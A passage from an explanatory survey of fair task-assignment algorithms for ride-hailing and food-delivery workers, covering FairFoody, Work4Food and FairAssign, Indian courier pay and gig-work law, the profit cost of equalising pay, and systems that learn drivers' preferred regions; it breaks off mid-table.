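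Drivers could also exploit these rules. A driver who refuses every poorly paid trip would have low recorded earnings and get priority for the next well-paid one. So would a driver who stays logged in while working for a competing platform. The platform could remove the advantage of refusing by counting refused offers as earnings, but this would also penalise drivers who have good reasons to refuse, such as an unsafe pickup or a trip that would lose money.

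None of the five simulations lets drivers decide how hard to work, so they can't show how large these effects would be. They also leave out an effect in the opposite direction. A bonus that gave unlucky drivers a few good trips early on could keep some of them from giving up the way drivers did in the simulation by de Ruijter and colleagues.

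## Fair pay and minimum wages in Indian food delivery

A dispatch rule can make couriers' incomes equal but still too low to live on if the day's orders bring in too little for the number of couriers at work. Researchers in Delhi worked on this problem in three linked projects, using data from a large, unnamed Indian food-delivery company. FairFoody (2022) divides work in proportion to the time each courier is logged in. Work4Food (2022) adds a minimum hourly wage. For FairAssign (2023), the researchers asked couriers what they would consider fair, then designed a lottery that moves couriers between neighbouring zones.

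### Half the pay for a tenth of the couriers

*FairFoody* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) reran six days of orders from three large cities in a simulator. It assigned every order using FoodMatch, an existing algorithm that minimises delivery time, and calculated what each courier would have earned. The top 10% of couriers received 50% of the total pay, while the bottom 60% shared 10%. These earnings are simulated, but they show how unequal pay becomes when dispatch considers only speed.

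Income per active hour was also very unequal, with a Gini coefficient between 0.51 and 0.56, so differences in working time don't explain the income gap. The choice of hours doesn't explain it either. In two of the cities, the best-paid and worst-paid quarters of workers spent similar shares of their time on the lunch and dinner rushes. In the third, the worst-paid quarter worked more at lunch.

The top and bottom earners worked in different places. In one city, the top earners delivered mostly in the west, where there were more orders, and the bottom earners mostly in the east. Couriers had described the same problem to Fairwork, an organisation that rates working conditions on platforms. They rarely got orders outside their chosen zone, so they had to ride back unpaid after a long delivery.

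Location is probably not the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues also tested Sühr and colleagues' rule, which weighs drivers' incomes against distance. In the busiest city, this rule made the areas where high and low earners worked slightly more alike than FairFoody did, but still left a Gini coefficient of 0.32.

### How FairFoody chooses a courier

FairFoody aims for equal income per active hour, which Gupta and colleagues chose over equal total income and max-min fairness. They define a courier's income rate as

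$$\text{income rate} = \frac{\text{driving time} + 0.8 \times \text{waiting time at restaurants}}{\text{active time}}$$

so a minute of waiting for food pays 80% as much as a minute of driving, and a minute without an order pays nothing. The software then works in rounds:

1. Every three minutes, it collects the unassigned orders and the available couriers.
2. If there are too many orders for the couriers, it combines orders that one person can deliver together without much delay.
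3. It searches outwards from each restaurant until it finds the nearest courier, and also considers others up to a fixed multiple of that distance.
4. For each possible pair, it calculates what the courier's income rate would be after the delivery.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, which DiDi also uses, picks the set of pairs with the lowest total.

Suppose two couriers have each been active for 100 minutes. One has earned 60 and the other 20, and a new order would take 20 minutes and pay 20. The order would bring the better-paid courier to 80/120 = 0.67 per minute and the other to 40/120 = 0.33, so FairFoody gives it to the lower earner. If both had the same income rate, FairFoody would give the order to whoever had been active longer, because it would raise that person's average less. FairFoody therefore doesn't favour newcomers the way Sühr's rule for hourly income did.

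Work is easier to share out in food delivery than in ride-hailing because restaurants need time to cook. If a meal takes nine minutes to prepare, a courier two minutes away and a courier eight minutes away would both arrive before it is ready, so either could take the order without delaying the customer.

### What it means that the problem resists approximation

Ideally, the software would minimize the gap between the highest and lowest income rates. Gupta and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a gap within any fixed multiple of the minimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

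Two couriers with equal active hours can earn the same from five orders that pay 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 if one takes both 3s and the other takes the three 2s. Software that goes down this list and always gives the next order to the lower earner would miss that split and leave them with 7 and 5. Checking every split is easy for five orders, but 50 orders can be split in more than 500 trillion ways. No known method quickly finds an equal split in every such case.

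Unlike many hard problems, this one gets no easier if the software only has to guarantee a gap at most twice the smallest possible. When an equal split exists, the smallest gap is 0, and twice 0 is still 0, so the software would still have to find the equal split every time. The same is true if the guarantee is a thousand times the smallest gap.

The proof matters less in practice than it may seem, because its standard treats a gap of 2 as infinitely worse than a gap of 0, although a courier might not notice the difference. For two couriers with equal hours, simply giving each order to the lower earner keeps the gap within the pay for one order. Still, the proof means that FairFoody has no guarantee, so only tests can show how well it works.

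### More equal pay, but longer drives

In the six-day simulation, FairFoody made pay much more equal and barely slowed deliveries.

| City | Gini, FoodMatch | Gini, FairFoody | Delivery time, FoodMatch | Delivery time, FairFoody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.518 | 0.035 | 15.2 min | 15.4 min |
| B | 0.512 | 0.047 | 15.4 min | 15.5 min |
| C | 0.562 | 0.035 | 16.0 min | 16.2 min |

The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid courier shrank less, by 43% to 65%, so a few couriers' pay was still far from everyone else's. About three-quarters of couriers earned more than before. In city B, the courier at the 25th percentile of hourly income delivered 31 orders in six days instead of 12, while the one at the 95th percentile delivered 115 instead of 264.

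High earners might have been better at the job and left once their pay fell. Gupta and colleagues checked this by comparing how much longer than the minimum each courier's deliveries took. On average, couriers who lost income and those who gained differed by 11 to 68 seconds, depending on the city. They conclude that the two groups were similarly skilled.

Nair, Yadav and colleagues (2022) found in *Gigs with Guarantees* that couriers worked 29% to 41% longer under FairFoody than under FoodMatch to deliver the same orders, because FairFoody often sent someone from farther away. FairFoody also increased carbon emissions by about half.

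Both papers assume that platforms pay couriers for their time, so the extra driving contributed to the gains in income at the platform's expense. Indian couriers typically get a small fee per order instead. Under that system, FairFoody would still share out orders more equally, but couriers would do the extra driving unpaid and cover the fuel themselves.

### How many couriers a wage floor can support

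A minimum hourly wage raises a question that FairFoody doesn't deal with, because the money for wages is limited and the number of couriers isn't. Suppose that in one lunch hour, a platform's orders require 25 hours of delivery work, and it pays ₹400 for each. The total is ₹10,000. With a wage floor of ₹100 per active hour, that is enough for

$$\frac{10{,}000}{100} = 100 \text{ couriers},$$

each busy for a quarter of the hour. If 125 log in, the average falls to ₹80. Dispatch can then lift some couriers above the floor only by leaving others further below it.

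| Hour | Total pay for orders | Couriers the floor supports | Couriers logged in | Average pay | Extra money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | ₹10,000 | 100 | 100 | ₹100 | ₹0 |
| Lunch | ₹10,000 | 100 | 125 | ₹80 | ₹2,500 |
| Afternoon | ₹4,000 | 40 | 100 | ₹40 | ₹6,000 |

Under a minimum wage, each additional courier adds ₹100 an hour to the platform's wage bill but brings in no more orders. The platform can pay the extra money or limit how many couriers log in. If it does neither, some couriers will earn less than the minimum. A minimum wage may also attract more couriers, because it makes waiting for orders less risky.

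### Work4Food's guarantee

Work4Food turns the wage floor into a guaranteed amount of work. With a floor of ₹100 and a rate of ₹400 per hour of work, each courier needs 15 minutes of work per active hour. If there isn't enough work, the platform makes up the difference in cash. Its total cost is

$$C = p \sum_v W_v + p \sum_v \max(0,\; g A_v - W_v)$$

where $W_v$ is the time courier $v$ spends on deliveries, $A_v$ is the courier's active time, $p$ is the pay per hour of work, and $g$ is the guaranteed share of active time. To meet the floor, $p \times g$ must be at least the minimum hourly wage.

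When assigning orders, the software counts as a cost only the work that would take a courier above the guarantee. Suppose two couriers are each entitled to 60 minutes of work so far, and one has done 30 minutes and the other 70. Giving a 20-minute delivery to the first courier adds nothing to the platform's costs, because the platform would have to pay for that time anyway. Giving it to the second adds 20 minutes' pay. The software adds FoodMatch's measure of delay to this cost to account for speed.

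Nair and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the platform minimises its cost by setting $g$ to the share of active time for which there is work. If it guarantees less, it must pay a higher rate for each hour of work to reach the same wage floor. If it guarantees more, it must pay for work that doesn't exist. At the best setting, the total cost is the wage floor multiplied by couriers' total logged-in hours. With 125 couriers at lunch, that comes to ₹12,500, however well the software assigns orders.

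A platform that wants to spend less therefore has to reduce the hours couriers are logged in. In one version of Work4Food, couriers who want to log in first state how long they plan to stay. The software then uses similar past cases to predict how much work they will get, given their location, their planned hours, the number of couriers and the volume of orders. If the predicted pay is below the floor, the software doesn't let them log in.

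Another version admits every courier and guarantees each one the amount of work predicted for them. Couriers know their minimum earnings in advance, but those in quiet areas get a smaller guarantee, which may be below the pay floor.

### What the floor costs

The log-in limit made the most difference in city A, the smallest of the three.

| System | Delivery time | Gini of income per active hour | Work per courier | CO₂ |
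|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodMatch | 15.65 min | 0.60 | 1.83 h | 46 t |
| FairFoody | 15.98 min | 0.07 | 2.36 h | 68 t |
| Work4Food, open log-in | 16.45 min | 0.10 | 1.70 h | 46 t |
| Work4Food, limited log-in | 17.10 min | 0.24 | 1.94 h | 41 t |
| Work4Food, personal guarantees | 16.48 min | 0.25 | 1.68 h | 46 t |

With open log-in, Work4Food made incomes almost as equal as FairFoody did, without the extra driving. Customers waited less than a minute longer than under FoodMatch. Limiting log-ins added another 39 seconds.

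Nair and colleagues don't report how many couriers the software turned away. If total work stayed the same, the rise in work per courier from 1.70 to 1.94 hours implies that about one in eight couldn't log in. In the two larger cities, the same calculation gives about one in a hundred. Couriers who can't log in have no active hours, so a Gini coefficient based on active hours leaves them out.

In city B, which had about 13,400 couriers and 159,000 orders a day, Work4Food with open log-in cost the platform 6% more than FoodMatch, which had no wage floor. About a ninth of Work4Food's cost was payments to couriers who didn't get enough work. Limiting log-ins reduced these payments by up to 70% across the three cities. Work4Food would cost up to 25% less than FoodMatch or FairFoody if they had to meet the same wage floor.

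The 6% applies only if the platform pays the same hourly rate for delivery work under both systems. In city B, couriers had work for only about a quarter of their active time, so the rate had to be four times the wage floor. A platform that currently pays less would have to raise pay for every delivery, and the 6% doesn't include that increase.

One test suggests that paying couriers to wait is better than sending them on longer drives. In city A, Nair and colleagues raised Work4Food's guarantee by a third, to match the share of time FairFoody paid couriers for. Incomes became even more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.02, and couriers did 20% less work than under FairFoody.

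Work4Food can also give couriers with better ratings a larger guarantee. Nair and colleagues tested this with invented ratings, raising or lowering the guarantee by up to 20%. But if the average guarantee only just meets a legal minimum wage, lowering anyone's guarantee would break the law.

### What 30 couriers wanted

Nair and colleagues did not ask couriers whether they would accept a log-in limit. In *FairAssign*, Singh, Das and Chakraborty (2023) criticise both FairFoody and Work4Food for leaving couriers out, although Chakraborty worked on all three projects. They argue that FairFoody could keep pushing couriers around the city, and that Work4Food would make them feel more powerless by giving them "no control over when they are allowed to work".

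In the example with 125 couriers, each earns ₹80 in the lunch hour if the platform sets no limit on numbers. If it turns 25 away, they earn nothing and the other 100 earn ₹100 each. Total pay stays the same, so the floor costs the platform nothing extra, and the money for it comes from what the excluded couriers would have earned. Those with other work may lose little, but many depend on the platform for all their income. Because Work4Food's predictions depend partly on location, the software would probably turn away more couriers in quiet areas, the group that FairFoody was meant to help.

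Singh and colleagues interviewed 30 couriers in two large Indian cities, all men in their twenties and thirties. Each had chosen a zone when he joined his platform, usually the one closest to home, and could log in and collect orders only there. Platforms often refused requests to change zones. Most couriers thought that nearby zones with more restaurants got more orders, but they didn't know what happened in zones farther away.

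Of the 30 couriers interviewed, 26 had no objection to changing zones from day to day, provided that the zones were close to home and the platform paid for the travel. The other four worried about losing orders while they got to know a new area. Couriers also wanted to know their zone before the working day began. The sample was small and included no women, and each interview lasted only about ten minutes, but the interviews changed the researchers' goal. Couriers judged fairness by what others nearby were getting, so FairAssign is designed to give similar chances to couriers who live close together.

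Singh and colleagues report findings on zones and income but not on log-in limits, so their objection to Work4Food is their own argument, not something the couriers told them.

### A daily lottery for zones

FairAssign gives each courier a fixed probability of working in each zone and draws the actual zones every day. It sets the probabilities to keep travel from home short, with a minimum and maximum number of couriers per zone. For any two couriers $i$ and $j$, it also limits how much their chances can differ:

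$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |x_{ic} - x_{jc}| \le F(i,j)$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is the probability that courier $i$ works in zone $c$, and $F(i,j)$ is smaller the closer couriers $i$ and $j$ live to each other. $F$ can also depend on ratings.

Suppose couriers M and N are neighbours. A courier gets 20 deliveries a day in the busy zone nearby and 10 in the quiet one. With fixed zones, M always works in the busy zone and gets 20, while N works in the quiet one and gets 10. If the limit $F$ is 0.1, FairAssign could send M to the busy zone on 60% of days and N on 50%. M would then average 16 deliveries a day and N 15.

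The draws can't be independent, because zones have limited places. If four couriers each toss a coin to choose between two zones with two places each, they split evenly in only 6 of the 16 possible outcomes. FairAssign links the draws, so that when one courier's chance of a place rises, another's falls. In this example, it could put the couriers in pairs and toss one coin per pair to decide which courier goes to which zone. Each courier still has an even chance of either zone, and both zones always get two people.

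Singh and colleagues tested the lottery on six days of orders from the same three cities. Couriers could work only in the ten zones nearest to home, and FoodMatch assigned the orders once couriers had their zones. The Gini coefficients measure inequality in the number of deliveries, so they aren't comparable with those for hourly income.

| City | Gini, FoodMatch | Gini, FairAssign | Gini, FairFoody | Extra distance, FairAssign | Extra distance, FairFoody |
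|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 3% | 35% |
| B | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 11% | 30% |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 4% | 24% |

The lottery reduced inequality less than FairFoody did in two of the three cities, but it required much less driving. It narrowed the income gap by 21% in city A, 17% in B and 9% in C, according to the measure closest to what couriers had described, which gives more weight to differences between neighbours. Couriers in city C rarely changed zones, which may be why the lottery helped least there.

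Couriers with equal chances each day can still have unequal earnings over a week. If each courier has an even chance of the busy or the quiet zone each day, one in 64 will draw the quiet zone six days in a row. FairAssign also has no wage floor, so it avoids the conflict between guaranteeing a minimum wage and letting couriers log in freely, but doesn't resolve it. It assumes every courier has a place in some zone, and has no rule for days when too many people want to work.

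### Pay and the law since 2025

Couriers across India went on strike on 25 and 31 December 2025. Their unions said pay had fallen from ₹80 an order to as little as ₹5–10, as Bose (2025) reported in *From heroes to expendable*. The low figure can't be typical, because data from the staffing company TeamLease, cited by Storyboard18, put pay for standard food orders at ₹50–70.

Deepinder Goyal, co-founder of Zomato, one of India's largest food-delivery platforms, responded that its couriers had earned an average of ₹102 an hour before tips in 2025, up from ₹92 in 2024, according to NDTV's *They Earned Rs 102 Per Hour In 2025*. The average covers all logged-in time, including waiting. At that rate, a courier who works 260 hours a month earns about ₹26,500, or ₹21,000 after fuel and vehicle upkeep, according to Outlook Business' *Jobs Flexibility, 10% Pay Hike*.

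A union replied that couriers made about ₹81 an hour, or ₹21,000 for 260 hours, according to Dhanam's *Zomato CEO, gig workers trade claims over pay, safety and 10-minute deliveries*. The two sides therefore agree on what a full-time courier takes home, but disagree about whether to count pay before or after costs and whether the take-home amount is enough.

If Zomato's average is ₹102 an hour, a minimum of ₹100 an hour would require almost perfectly equal hourly pay, extra money or fewer logged-in hours. Pay also seems to depend heavily on where people work. In a 2024 survey reported in Outlook Business' *Pay, Education, Demographics*, over 43% of respondents earned less than ₹500 a day after expenses, including almost everyone in smaller cities. Of those who earned ₹500–1,000, 88% worked in Bengaluru.

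Goyal also said that the average courier worked only 38 days in 2025. This seems to contradict Fairwork's finding, which FairFoody relied on, that most couriers work full time. Both could be true if Zomato's average includes many people who tried the job briefly, while Fairwork mostly reached those who stayed. A log-in limit would take away occasional couriers' freedom to work when they like and could reduce full-time couriers' main income.

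Of the Indian platforms Fairwork (2024) rated, only the grocery service bigbasket and the home-services company Urban Company had a policy that guaranteed all workers at least the local minimum wage after costs. Fairwork did not credit the food-delivery platforms Zomato and Swiggy with such a policy.

Urban Company's more recent terms show how a platform can guarantee earnings in exchange for control over working time. In *Why gig workers can’t choose working hours even in extreme weather* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a worker said the company guaranteed ₹45,000 a month to people who were available for 80 hours at set times on weekdays, and at weekends. She said the app now assigned her bookings automatically, and she could cancel only four in 28 days before the company sent her for retraining or paused her access. She typically earned ₹30,000–40,000. This is one person's account, and Urban Company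 had not responded to questions when the article appeared.

Indian law has changed too, but mainly on social security. The Code on Social Security, which took effect in late 2025, provides for accident insurance, health benefits and old-age protection for gig workers. Platforms are to contribute 1–2% of their revenue, capped at 5% of what they pay workers. At Zomato's average pay, the cap would be about ₹5 per logged-in hour. By late November 2026, the government had appointed a board to recommend schemes but had not set the contribution rate or a start date, according to Business Standard's *For gig and platform workers, welfare promises remain a distant reality* (2026).

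Karnataka and Telangana have gone further with their own gig-work laws. In July, the Karnataka High Court refused to suspend the state's law and ordered platforms to deposit a disputed welfare fee (Business Today, *Karnataka HC directs Swiggy, Zomato, Zepto and others to deposit gig workers'*, 2026). Telangana's new law combines a levy on each transaction with rules on algorithmic transparency (Jagrati Gupta, *Beyond the app*).

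To qualify for benefits under the national code, a worker must work with one platform for at least 90 days in a financial year, or with several for a total of 120. Someone who worked Zomato's average of 38 days would need many more days on other apps. Business Standard quotes a union organiser who wants basic health and accident cover to start on the day a worker registers. If a platform limited log-ins to protect hourly pay, the couriers it turned away could also lose days they need to qualify for insurance.

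## How much profit equal pay costs

When a platform limits log-ins to protect hourly pay, the couriers it turns away bear much of the cost. If everyone stays and the software shares out jobs more equally, the platform usually bears the cost instead, through longer pickups and lost trips. Estimates of how much profit it loses range from none to nearly all, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much workers differ and what has to be equal.

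### A trade-off curve for two drivers

In the example of drivers A and B, each order pays 10 and yields 9 if A takes it or 7 if B does. The dispatcher can give B none, one or two of the four orders.

| Orders for B | A earns | B earns | Gini coefficient | Objective | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 34 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 32 | 11.1% |

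Plotting the objective against the Gini coefficient gives the trade-off curve. The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable objective that the platform gives up, which for full equality is

$$\frac{36 - 32}{36} = 11.1\%.$$

The curve is a straight line here because each order moved to B adds 2 km of driving and lowers profit by 2. If B were 0.5 km farther than A from one order, 3.5 km farther from another and much farther from the rest, the dispatcher would move the order that adds 0.5 km first. Halving the Gini coefficient would then cost 0.5 in profit, and removing the other half would cost another 3.5.

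The platform could also avoid the cost by sharing money instead of jobs. It could send A every time, keep the objective at 36 and pay each driver 20. But A would then do all the driving for half the pay, and might not stay for long. Zhao and colleagues' plan for Chengdu is similar. It first maximises revenue and then reallocates earnings, and they prove that this leaves no income gap between drivers who start in the same place at the same time.

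### When drivers are interchangeable

Suppose A and B swap places every day, and the dispatcher always sends the nearer driver. Each earns 40 one day and nothing the next, so both average 20 a day, and the objective stays at 36. Equal pay over two days therefore costs nothing, while equal pay within each day would cost 4 a day.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this result. Their objective adds the platform's income to a fairness score for drivers' incomes, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. One such score is the generalised Gini function, which ranks the incomes from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

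$$\text{GGF} = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \dots + w_N v_{(N)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_N$$

Here $v_{(1)}$ is the lowest income, and the weights add up to 1. Tu and colleagues halve the weight with each step up the income ranking, so in a large fleet the lowest earner has about half the total weight. Giving the lowest earner all the weight would be max-min fairness.

Alpha-fairness uses a single number, $\alpha$, to set how much low incomes count:

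$$\rho_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} v_n^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average income. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean (for two drivers, the square root of the product of their incomes). For very large $\alpha$ it approaches the lowest income. With two drivers, halving the weight at each step gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| A and B earn | Average | Generalised Gini function | Alpha-fairness, α = 1 |
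|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Halving every income halves both scores but doesn't change the Gini coefficient. If A and B don't swap places and the platform adds $\lambda$ times the generalised Gini function to its objective, it will choose equal pay when $\lambda$ is above 0.6 and send A every time when $\lambda$ is below 0.6.

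Neither score can exceed the average, and both equal the average when all incomes are the same. If drivers are identical, the software can choose the plan with the best combined income for the platform and the average driver, then assign its roles at random. This changes neither the platform's income nor the average, and every driver's expected income equals the average, so no other plan can score higher.

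This result is about expected income, the average a driver would earn over many repetitions. Drivers in the grid city also had equal expected incomes if their starting places were random, yet the Gini coefficient after one week reached 0.45. A platform can therefore give drivers equal chances without losing profit, even when equalizing their actual pay for the week would reduce it. Real workers also differ in ways that drawing lots can't remove, such as where they live and when they can work.

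Tu and colleagues tested their method in a simulator based on New York taxi records, with 15 zones. Every three minutes, the software sets prices, matches taxis with passengers and moves empty taxis. They trained the software on the platform's income plus the drivers' average income, then replaced the average with the generalised Gini function to score it. They compared it with a rule that serves the lowest earner first.

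| Taxis | Score, learned system | Score, lowest earner first | Price multiplier, learned system | Price multiplier, lowest earner first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 421 | 260 | 3.04 | 5.10 |
| 180 | 597 | 308 | 1.89 | 5.10 |
| 300 | 602 | 318 | 1.38 | 5.10 |

The gap is a poor measure of the profit lost by favouring low earners, because the rule also charged much higher prices, which drive passengers away. With 60 taxis, cars were occupied 36% of the time under the rule and 83% under the learned system. A better fixed price might have closed much of the gap. In a smaller test with four zones, the learned system scored almost as well with one well-chosen price as with prices that changed by route.

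Tu and colleagues' smaller test, with 60 taxis, also shows why the draw matters. With random draws, the system scored 45.9 on average income and 44.2 on the generalised Gini function, so incomes were close to equal. When the software always picked the taxis with the lowest numbers, the average barely changed, but the generalised Gini score was clearly lower.

Sharing work can also cost little profit when there are drivers to spare. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* tested 50 drivers at a quarter of normal demand. Dispatch rules with a driver-fairness term served a larger share of requests than rules without one, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. A fairness term can't raise service above the maximum possible, so the rules without one must have fallen short of that maximum.

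### Riders who cancel on some drivers

Drivers aren't interchangeable if customers treat them differently. In *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, Xu and Xu (2020) study riders who cancel after seeing a driver's name and photo. They cite a 2017 report that Black Uber and Lyft drivers earned $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for all other drivers, and that women earned $14.26, compared with $16.61 for men. They attribute part of these gaps to discriminatory cancellations. When riders are scarce, a platform can avoid cancellations by sending riders the drivers they prefer, which leaves other drivers with less work.

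In the model, a driver's type combines location and demographic group. Riders arrive one at a time, and each leaves after a certain number of failed matches. For each pair $f$ of a driver type and a request type, $p_f$ is the probability that the rider accepts, $w_f$ is the profit from the trip and $x_f$ is how often the platform plans to offer that match. A linear programme, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, then has two goals:

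$$\text{Profit: } \max \sum_f w_f\, p_f\, x_f \qquad\qquad \text{Fairness: } \max \min_u \frac{\sum_{f \in E_u} p_f\, x_f}{B_u}$$

$B_u$ is the number of drivers of type $u$, and $E_u$ is the set of pairs that include them. The fairness goal is to make trips per driver as high as possible for the type that gets the fewest. Fares are not part of this goal, so a type that gets only short trips can still count as fairly treated.

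The software solves the programme once for each goal. When a rider arrives, it follows the profit plan with probability $\alpha$ and the fairness plan with probability $\beta$, where $\alpha + \beta$ is at most 1. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to alpha-fairness. Xu and Xu prove that a refined version achieves at least $0.46\alpha$ of the best possible profit and $0.46\beta$ of the best possible fairness. If both probabilities are 0.5, the platform gets at least 23% of each. They also prove that no method can guarantee more than 0.51 of the best possible result for either goal, or shares for the two goals that add up to more than 1.

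A platform should expect to do much better than these guarantees. Even if it cares only about profit, the guarantee is just 46%, because the software assigns rides before later requests arrive and the proof covers the worst case. Xu and Xu tested a simpler version on New York taxi trips, with invented racial groups and acceptance rates, and it stayed above its guaranteed minimum. *Exploring the Tradeoff Between System Profit and Income Equality Among Ride-Hailing Drivers* (Xu and Xu, 2024) reports that tests on real and synthetic data support the theory.

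The proof of the upper limit uses an extreme case. Suppose there are two groups of drivers of equal size and 101 riders, each of whom leaves after one cancellation. All riders accept drivers from one group, but only one in 100 accepts a driver from the other. To give both groups the same number of trips, the platform must send one rider to the popular group and 100 to the unpopular one. It then completes about two trips instead of 101, so the price of fairness is 98%.

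The lost profit depends on how strongly riders discriminate. If half of them accepted drivers from the unpopular group, giving both groups equal trips would cost a third of total profit. The platform would earn that money by going along with riders' prejudice, so the usual baseline of "best attainable profit" is hard to defend here. A platform could reduce the loss by making it harder for riders to cancel because of a driver's group.

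### Dividing routes between couriers

In *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, Hosseini and Schierreich study couriers on fixed pay who start and end at one depot. The fairest plan is the one that makes the longest route as short as possible.

Strict equality can waste driving. Suppose two couriers serve three customers, one 1 km west of the depot, one 1 km east and one 2 km east. If one courier serves both eastern customers, the round trips are 4 km and 2 km. The routes are equal only if the courier who goes west also serves the nearer eastern customer, although the other courier drives past that address anyway. Both then drive 4 km, so total driving rises by a third and neither courier has a shorter route.

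Hosseini and Schierreich call a plan non-wasteful if it has no such avoidable trips. Software can quickly make any plan non-wasteful without lengthening anyone's route. Finding the plan whose longest route is as short as possible is harder, and how hard depends on the map.

| Delivery area | Is there a fast method for the fairest plan? |
|---|---|
| Few orders, or few dead ends | Yes |
| All customers along a single road | Yes |
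| A separate road to each customer, all equally long | Yes |
| A main road with customers one step off it, all steps equally long | Yes |
| Any branching roads with equal steps and a fixed number of couriers | Yes, but it slows sharply as couriers are added |
| A separate road to each customer, with different lengths | No, even for two couriers |
| Roads that branch again one step from the depot, with equal steps | No, if the number of couriers can grow |

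"No" means that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. The difficulty is the same as in FairFoody's problem of splitting unequal orders evenly, but it matters less here because the longest route is never zero, so a plan can come within a few percent of the best one. Small batches also fall under the first row of the table.

### What 2.5% more on routes can buy

In *Equity-Driven Workload Allocation for Crowdsourced Last-Mile Delivery*, Sobhanan, Charkhgard and Dayarian measured the trade-off for a company whose couriers deliver parcels from a depot in their own vehicles. The company first finds the cheapest routes, then sets a limit on how much more it will spend to share the work more equally. It pays couriers for both deliveries and mileage, so the extra driving costs them nothing.

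In a simulated day with four delivery zones, spending up to 2.5% more on routes reduced inequality by 23% to 39%, depending on the zone. Spending up to 10% more reduced it by 49% to 72%. On average, the first 2.5% produced about half of the improvement, as one would expect if the software first moves the orders that cost least to move. Sun and colleagues' learned system also raised the lowest incomes at little cost in one test. In the published version of the parcel study, Sobhanan and colleagues report a possible improvement of up to 65% for the same 2.5%.

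The number of couriers mattered more than the budget. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) in the zone with the most orders.

| Extra spending on routes | Fewest couriers possible | 50% more couriers | Twice as many couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Up to 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Up to 10% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

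With the fewest couriers, work was almost equal before the company spent anything, partly because of how Sobhanan and colleagues measure it. They adjust each courier's profit for the size of the vehicle, which gives the delivery rate times the square of the share of the vehicle that is full. When the company hires as few couriers as it can, nearly every vehicle is full, so everyone scores about the same. But a courier with room for 500 units still earns two and a half times as much as one with room for 200. The measure also excludes couriers who don't get a place, as does Work4Food's version with limited log-ins.

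A small rise in costs can also take a large share of profit. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 95, half of which are for routes. Spending 2.5% more on routes would cost the company about 1.2, nearly a quarter of its profit of 5.

### Orders that take too long

A different argument is that treating all orders alike wastes drivers' time when demand is high. Suppose a driver can spend an hour on three nearby orders that pay 10 each, or on one with a distant pickup that pays 15. Taking the distant order brings in 15 instead of 30. *Coordination of competitive robots and workers in on-demand logistics services* (2026) calls the total loss from such dispatch the "price of equity", and estimates from real data that it can reach 24% of a platform's revenue at peak times.

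The 24% is the maximum cost of serving every order, not of paying workers equally. A platform could turn down the slow orders and still share the good ones evenly among its drivers, but customers in hard-to-reach places would then have orders refused.

The paper proposes giving the less profitable orders to robots, such as self-driving cars, and keeping the better ones for people. It finds that with the right number of robots, workers could recover all the earnings they lose to indiscriminate dispatch. The robots would benefit society only if they cost no more than about 150,000 yuan per vehicle. Taxing part of the workers' gains to subsidise the robots would raise that limit to about 300,000 yuan.

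### Drivers who leave

Most of these estimates assume that the same people keep working whatever they earn. In the two-driver example, equal pay costs 4 a day, or 40 over ten days. But if B quits after ten days without an order, and the platform has to spend 60 to find another driver for the evening rush, always sending A costs more than equal pay. Giving B one order a day costs 20 over the same period and might be enough to keep B. If the platform never needs a second driver, it loses nothing when B quits.

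Equal pay can also lead high earners to leave. A's income falls from 40 to 20, and if A leaves, B has to take all four orders and the objective drops to 28. Sobhanan and colleagues raise the same concern about couriers with large vehicles, who expect more in return for what they contribute.

A single-day model misses both effects, so it can overstate or understate the price of fairness. Evidence from Lyft suggests that such a model can overstate the price. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* found that a change that benefited drivers didn't reduce the company's earnings or make the service worse for riders. Drivers spent more of their time on paid trips, and the market also grew, which a model with a fixed number of orders can't capture.

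## Learning where drivers prefer to work

The price of fairness measures only money, but drivers also care where a job takes them. Some want to stay close to home, while others prefer the airport or the city centre. A rule that gives the next well-paid trip to the lowest earner may send that driver across the city to somewhere they would rather avoid. Several recent systems try to learn workers' preferences from their past behaviour. If the learned preferences are accurate, they may show that some income gaps reflect drivers' choices.

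### Three kinds of region

*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a dispatch system that tries to keep drivers out of areas they dislike without making passengers wait longer. In an earlier project, drivers said they preferred certain areas, such as those near their homes, and that platforms often sent them elsewhere. Trip records from Shenzhen, China, also show that some drivers keep to a few regions while others cover much of the city.

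HCRide doesn't ask drivers which areas they like. It counts how often each driver went to each region, then sorts the regions into three groups:

- Preferred regions are those the driver visited more often than a set threshold.
- Acceptable regions are close to a preferred one. The more often the driver visited the preferred region, the farther this acceptable zone extends.
- Disliked regions are all the others.

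Suppose the threshold is 20 visits, and each visit to a preferred region extends the acceptable zone around it by 0.1 km. Driver T went to the station area 60 times, so everything within 6 km of it is acceptable.

| Region | T's visits | Distance from the station | Group | Cost of sending T there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 60 | 0 km | Preferred | 0 |
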